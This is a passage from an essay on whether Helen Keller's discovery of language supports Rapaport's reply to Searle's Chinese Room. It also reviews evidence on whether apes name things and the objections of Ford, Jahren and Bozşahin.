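Terrace thought the apes that came closest to naming were two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, who used a keyboard of symbols. In an experiment by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues, each chimpanzee looked at five objects, none of them food, and went to another room. There he pressed the symbol for the object he was going to pick, then came back and handed an object to the experimenter. Out of 53 trials, Sherman picked the object he had announced 50 times and Austin 46 times. They were supposed to get only praise for this. Terrace accepted that they were directing someone's attention to an object, but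 he did not count this as naming for its own sake, because the experimenters had remarked that the two clearly expected a reward, whether food, tickling or praise.

### Was this what Keller gained?

Rapaport sees a close parallel between Keller before the well house and Terrace's apes. She spelled words as a game that earned her cake, much as the apes signed for rewards. Even the signs she had invented herself, he writes, had always served some concrete end. After the well house, she wanted to know the names of things for their own sake.

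That last claim is too strong. Keller had already asked for the words for parts of her own body, which she could not have wanted anyone to fetch, and her sad sign for her absent mother looks more like a comment than a request. Elsewhere, Rapaport more cautiously calls the evidence unclear, and thinks Keller probably did intend to communicate before the well house but was often frustrated because she had no name for the naming relation.

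If so, T-naming and the idea of a name are different achievements. A toddler who says "cow" may want to share what she has noticed without having any beliefs about words (though Terrace thought she also shows that she knows the cow has a name). When Cassie acquires the node b5, she does not acquire a wish to tell anybody anything. The SNePS model does not include T-naming, though T-naming may well explain why names came to matter so much to Keller.

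Rapaport argues that, whether or not animals have intentions to communicate, a computer "can be given them". Researchers in computational linguistics had already built programs that plan what to say to achieve some effect on a hearer. On his account, Cassie would mean something by a word when talking to Oscar, another SNePS agent, if she had a concept in mind and uttered her word for it, assuming that Oscar used the word for a corresponding concept and intending him to think of that concept. Rapaport allows that the Chinese Room, taken literally, might fail to understand Chinese because Searle's description leaves out any intention to communicate. In his view, this would only mean that Searle had not described a complete program.

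Searle might object that a programmed intention is just more syntax. Rapaport asks what a "real" intention would have that a programmed one lacks. His example is a program that works out the meanings of unfamiliar words from their context and sometimes needs more information to define them. He argues that this need is real and could lead the program to ask a question. Such a desire might not feel like anything, but he does not see why it would have to.

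The example is a fair reply to someone who thinks a program cannot need anything. It works less well against Terrace, because a program that asks a question to complete a definition is making a request. To count as T-naming, the program would have to mention a thing only so that someone else knew it had the thing in mind. A programmer could easily make it announce whatever it was processing, but it is unclear what would make such an announcement an act of sharing for its own sake rather than just another output.

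### Chantek and Kanzi

Rapaport also doubts that apes are incapable of T-naming. His main evidence is a 1990 study by Lyn Miles of Chantek, an orangutan who learned sign language. Out of about 97 uses of signs that Miles cites, he finds four that do not look like requests for the thing named, and he gives another explanation for each:

| What Chantek signed | When | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
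| "car" | passing his caregiver's car on a walk | he was tired and wanted a ride |
| "time" | his caregiver looked at her pocket watch | he wanted to know the time, or the sign meant the watch |
| "Coke drink" | he had just finished his Coke | he wanted another |
| "time drink" | his caregiver looked at her watch | he was thirsty |

Rapaport finds it hard to believe that Chantek had the concepts needed to want to know the time. If "time" was his sign for the watch, he may have been naming it, and this is perhaps the best of the four cases. Other things Chantek did are at least as suggestive. He showed his caregivers objects he already had, and he made the sign for biting with the blades of a pair of scissors in place of his hands. When he wanted to know what something was called, he held out his hands for a caregiver to shape into the sign, much as Keller patted Sullivan's hand. Terrace,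 who had only Miles's earlier results from 1983, found no function in Chantek's signing except to make requests.

Kanzi, a pygmy chimpanzee (bonobo) who picked up keyboard symbols by watching people use them, had similar figures. Patricia Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh counted 4% statements and 96% requests, and said that a child would normally make a much larger share of statements. But they pointed out that humans controlled Kanzi's setting, so he had to ask for things, whereas an ape in the wild might announce what it was about to do. They also suspected a bias in how researchers interpret children. Because researchers expect children to end up talking, they may credit them with naming at a stage where they deny it to apes.

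Rapaport adds another argument, which he admits may be weaker. A speaker can think of things that do not exist, so a name must always convey the concept in the speaker's mind. A speaker who uses a name therefore always tells the hearer what they are thinking of, which makes every use T-naming. But then T-naming no longer marks the difference that interested Terrace, which is whether the speaker also wants the thing.

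### Later evidence on apes

In an early reply to Terrace, Patterson, Patterson and Brentari (1987), in *Language in Child, Chimp, and Gorilla*, argued that the gap he saw between apes and children rested on selective citation. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, still hold that an ape signs "dog" to get food, while an infant who says "dog" gets conversation in return.

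Much of the later evidence supports him. According to *Thirty years of great ape gestures* (2018), requests made up about 96 to 98% of what signing apes produced in the only two systematic studies, one of which was the Kanzi study. The remainder had no clear function, and the apes may just have recognized something and made the sign for it. That could also explain Chantek's "time". *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022) describes a direct test by Michael Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter, who watched three young human-raised chimpanzees and staged the kind of surprising events that make infants point. The chimpanzees never pointed or held anything up just to share it.

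Three animals are a small sample, though, and other researchers have reported the opposite. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists many apes, Kanzi among them, that pointed to inform someone or to share interest. Several of these cases are weak evidence against Terrace, because the ape was answering a question such as "Where is your nose?" Researchers may also miss comments in apes' natural gestures, because they usually infer a gesture's meaning from the response that satisfies the ape. *Are ape gestures like words?* (2022) points out that this method is suited to finding requests. *Declarative referential gesturing in a wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)* (Wilke, Lahiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a chimpanzee showing something to another, apparently just to share attention, but this was a gesture and not a name.

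*Nonhuman Primates do Declare!* (2011) is the most relevant study because it covers symbols as well as gestures. It compared two bonobos and a chimpanzee, all trained in language, with two children. Spontaneous statements made up a smaller proportion of the apes' communication than of the children's, but the apes named objects, commented on other individuals and referred to past and future events. If those interpretations of the apes' behavior are correct, Terrace was right that apes comment much less than children but wrong that only humans comment at all.

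## Whether Keller's situation was a Chinese Room

Rapaport does not set out his argument from Keller in numbered steps, but a reconstruction would run roughly as follows:

1. Keller at first handled symbols that she did not understand.
2. She later came to understand them.
3. What changed in between was the organization of the symbols inside her.
4. A computer's symbols can have the same organization.
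5. Therefore a computer can come to understand language.

None of Rapaport's critics denies that Keller came to understand language, but Jason Ford denies that she started in a position like Searle-in-the-room's. Cem Bozşahin doubts that reorganizing her symbols could explain what happened to her. Neal Jahren doubts that a computer's symbols would stand for anything to the computer, however it organized them.

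The conclusion also follows only if the new organization was enough by itself to produce understanding. Turning the key starts a car's engine, but only if the car has fuel. Keller had drunk water and washed in it for years before anyone spelled the word to her. If understanding also requires experience of that kind, or a human brain, a computer with the same organization might not understand.

### How much was Keller like the man in the room?

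Rapaport concedes that Keller could not have passed a Turing test in the days before the well-house episode. He calls this a large gap between her and Searle-in-the-room, who does pass.

Searle's story is about someone who produces fluent Chinese without understanding any of it. Keller was never in that position with English. At the start of April 1887, she could spell 29 words. By the time her English was good enough for a Turing test, which Rapaport puts more than a year later, she understood most of what she said, though she still parroted some words before she learned their meaning. Her life therefore can't show what would happen to someone who was fluent but understood nothing. It may still show that a person can begin with meaningless symbols and come to understand them.

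Rapaport thinks Searle-in-the-room could do at least as well as Keller, and he supports this with two experiences of his own. One, which he calls the Japanese Room, was his first look at the networks of the Japanese-speaking Cassie. He could have manipulated them, but he didn't know what they meant, and he felt like Searle-in-the-room. He believes he could have made sense of them if he had seen enough. McCarthy told him he would eventually arrive at the correct interpretation, but Rapaport asks only for one that fits all the evidence so far and that he could revise later.

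The Library Room is Rapaport's own experience with Library of Congress catalog numbers. He expects the objection that he worked out what they meant by going to the shelves and looking at real books. He answers that he was seeing images in his mind, so he was still linking one set of mental symbols to another. If someone rejects this, he says, he can explain what the numbers mean only by describing the books, and his descriptions will be more symbols.

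Even if that is right, he needed the images of the books to work out the numbers, whereas Searle-in-the-room never sees a hamburger. In the Japanese Room, he would also have had a first language and a lifetime of experience to draw on, like Harnad's codebreakers.

Another of Rapaport's examples shows the difficulty even better. He attended a phonology lecture with so many unexplained terms that he felt he was in a Chinese Room. At first he wanted to know what the terms meant. Then he realized that he needed to hear the sounds, or see pictures of the body parts the speaker was naming. He points out that a computer could also receive sounds and pictures, and that they would just be more symbols inside it. But they are not the kind of symbol that Searle-in-the-room receives.

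### Ford's objection

In a 2011 paper in *Minds and Machines*, published in the same issue as Rapaport's reply, Ford argues that Keller was never in a Chinese Room, because she could connect words with her experience of things, as she did at the pump. Searle-in-the-room has no opportunity to associate any Chinese symbol with his experiences or memories of what it stands for.

Ford also argues that Searle and Rapaport mean different things by "syntax". Searle denies that syntax is sufficient for semantics, and by syntax he means rules for handling symbols regardless of what the symbols mean. When Rapaport claims that syntax is sufficient, he is talking about a set that already contains both words and their meanings. According to Ford, Rapaport has then given up the idea that syntactic relations are independent of meaning.

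In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport (2010) answers that he has changed only the perspective, since merging words and meanings leaves all the relations as they were. He regards Searle's definitions as special cases of his own. But he accepts that there is another notion of meaning, on which "gold" refers to something outside anyone's head, such as the chemical element. If this is what Searle has in mind, Rapaport agrees that syntax is not enough for it. He adds that nothing else is either, because people have no more access to such meanings than computers do.

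This concedes a good deal to Ford, since Searle and Rapaport could then both be right. It also doesn't explain why the man in Searle's room understands questions about hamburgers in English but not in Chinese, although he is equally cut off from outside things in both languages. The obvious explanation on Rapaport's theory, and one Ford would largely share, is that the man's English words are linked to his concepts and memories, while the Chinese symbols are not.

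### Two versions of each reply

Ford constructs two versions each of the Robot Reply and the Systems Reply to show what Searle-in-the-room lacks. In each pair, one version is like Keller's situation, and Ford attributes the other to Rapaport.

| | Like Keller's situation | The version Ford attributes to Rapaport |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Reply: the man controls a robot from inside | He receives Chinese symbols along with pictures and sounds from a video screen and speakers | He receives only Chinese symbols, even from the robot's sensors |
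| Systems Reply: the man has memorized the rules and works outdoors | He receives Chinese symbols while somebody puts his other hand in water | He receives Chinese symbols while somebody finger-spells "w-a-t-e-r" into his other hand |

With his hand in the water, the man could guess that the symbols mean "water", "wet", "wet hand" or perhaps "I now immerse part of you in water". Further examples might narrow down the meaning. In the versions on the right, he can only connect symbols with other symbols, and Ford thinks it would take magic for him to understand them.

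Rapaport says he never held the versions on the right. He always meant the system to receive sights, touches and smells as well as language. He thinks the confusion comes partly from Searle, who wrote in 1990 that a standard computer model of vision would eventually print the sentence "There is a car coming toward me". Rapaport finds this astounding, since a system that sees a car coming should get out of the way. He expects a computer to encode a picture of a car, perhaps as an array of colored pixels, quite differently from a sentence, even though both encodings consist of zeros and ones.

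Rapaport's answer clarifies what he meant, but it also means Ford is right about the original room. Searle's man received only Chinese writing and English rules, whereas Keller received words together with dolls, cake and water. It's hard to see how she could have learned from the spelling alone. If she escaped from any of Searle's rooms, it was the one in his answer to the Robot Reply.

### What makes an experience meaningful?

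Ford accepts that Searle-in-the-room could learn Chinese if he had meaningful experiences and could associate them with the Chinese symbols he was receiving. Rapaport agrees, as long as "meaningful experiences" just means internal symbols for things. Ford means more than this. He thinks a computer's sensors would have to give it experience that is meaningful *before* the program does anything with it.

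Rapaport asks what "meaningful experience" could be. Searle regards it as a product of biology, and describes the causal properties it requires as those that can produce perception, understanding and the like. Rapaport objects that this is either circular or empty. On his own account, a signal from the eyes or a camera starts out as an uninterpreted symbol and becomes meaningful through its links to other symbols. This process could start either from meaningful ideas we are born with or from the first signals to arrive, which would become the background for interpreting later ones.

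He adds that even pictures need interpretation. Aboriginal Australian paintings usually show things from above, so someone used to them might think a standing horse in a Western painting was lying on its side.

Rapaport is right that the phrase "meaningful experience" explains nothing, but experience could matter even if nobody can explain how it gets its meaning. In his 2006 paper, Rapaport wrote that "w-a-t-e-r" was meaningless to Keller before the episode at the pump, while she already understood the cool something on her hand, and he considered this prior understanding crucial. So at the pump she connected a symbol she didn't understand with a thing she did. In Searle's version of the robot, the man has only symbols he doesn't understand.

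To treat the two cases alike, Rapaport has to say that Keller's familiarity with water was only skill in handling internal symbols. His theory includes this claim, but Keller's life is not evidence for it. Keller had known water for more than six years by the time Sullivan started writing letters about her, and no record shows how it first came to mean anything to her.

### Jahren on standing for something

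Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, argued that Rapaport's case against Searle is convincing only if one assumes strong AI. He wrote long before the Keller paper, so his target was the general theory. He held that understanding a language requires taking its signs to stand for something in the world, and he questioned whether a computer does this with what it stores. Rapaport replies that we have no direct access to the world either, and that a computer can assume there is a world outside and represent it. Jahren also argued that Searle-in-the-room could not tell whether a Chinese symbol was a proper name or a word for a property. Rapaport answers that people can speak a language without knowing its grammar. A French shop clerk once could not tell him whether the word for "wallet" was masculine or feminine, but she knew that one says "le portefeuille". The example supports his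 point about grammar, but the clerk knew what a wallet was, so it does not help with Jahren's main question of whether a computer takes its symbols to stand for things in the world.

### Which hand held the meaning?

In *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down* (2018), the cognitive scientist Bozşahin argues that if Keller had been in a Chinese Room, she could not have known that the water in one hand was the meaning of what Sullivan was spelling into the other. Only formal symbols may enter such a room, so she would have had to generate meanings herself, which she could do only if she already knew where to start.

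He thinks people are born able to connect words with meanings, and that children only have to learn which words go with which meanings. Children who are exposed to language develop it at about the same age across cultures, and he would expect the ages to vary widely if they had to learn the ability itself.

Rapaport replies that the question rests on a false assumption, because the water was syntax too. Keller's "room" received neuron firings representing water and neuron firings representing the spelled word, but no water itself. The two sets of firings differed only in the role they played for her, since she used one to interpret the other.

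This does not explain how they came to have those roles. Rapaport's best answer is that Keller began with what she already understood, the water. He notes that the roles can be reversed. He grew up in New York City and did not see a real rabbit until much later in life, so for him the word and pictures of rabbits came first. Familiarity might therefore explain which of two linked things serves as the meaning, but not why Keller took the link to be one of naming. If a familiar dog came in with an unfamiliar smell, she would hardly have taken the smell for the dog's name. So Bozşahin has found a real gap, which the SNePS model does not fill either.

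In Bozşahin's explanation of Keller's discovery, she already had some idea that things can have symbols, because she had spoken a few words before her illness. With Sullivan, she may at first have taken "doll" as a label for one particular doll, and then realized that it could apply to others. He treats the lesson with the new doll as her moment of insight. But in Keller's memoir that lesson ended with her smashing the doll, and the insight came afterwards at the pump. His explanation could still be right about how she came to use words more generally, but the doll lesson is poor evidence for it.

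More generally, Bozşahin claims that computers cannot be "syntax all the way down". To run a program, a computer translates it into simpler and simpler instructions, until it reaches instructions that its circuits carry out directly. Bozşahin calls these non-syntactic primitives, and he thinks any system that learns a language also needs a starting point it does not have to translate further. Rapaport answers that these starting points are also syntax, and that we understand them only through their relations to the rest of the system.

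Bozşahin is right that a computer has to do things as well as store symbols. Rapaport can accept this, because he has always distinguished a program from the processor that carries it out. But an instruction such as "move one space to the right" has nothing to do with water, so such instructions would not give a computer the meaning of "water". Bozşahin himself says that providing meanings would take a further theory, tested against evidence, of how words and meanings correspond.

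### Does understanding need a link to the world?

Bozşahin also took Rapaport to have said in 1988 that meaning requires a causal link to the world. Rapaport corrects this by quoting the 1988 paper, where he wrote that a computer will have such links, through perception, but does not need them to understand language, because it has no access to the links themselves. Keller's interpretation of "w-a-t-e-r" did not depend on where the water came from or how it became neuron firings.

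This seems to conflict with his reply to Ford, in which he insists that the input must include sights and other sensations. The two positions are compatible if understanding requires an internal representation of water, whether or not actual water caused it. In that case, a programmer could copy the representations into a computer without sensors, and it would understand as well as one that had acquired them through a camera. Searle's complaint would then apply to the copied pictures as much as to the Chinese writing, and Rapaport would again have to answer that links among symbols are enough for understanding.

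Rapaport does give an example of a computer learning a word without any sensors. A SNePS program read a passage adapted from Malory about a white "brachet" that ran beside a hart and bayed. It also had stored facts, such as that only hounds bay and that hounds are hunting dogs. From these it inferred that a brachet is a small, white, valuable hound that can bite, bay and hunt. This is close to the definition in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, a kind of hound that hunts by scent.

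But the program could add this word to its vocabulary only because its programmers had already given it the other words and the facts about hounds. Rapaport does not claim that Searle-in-the-room could learn everything about hamburgers just by reading about them. Keller had no such vocabulary to build on when Sullivan arrived, but she had her own signs and years of touching, smelling and tasting the things Sullivan was about to name.
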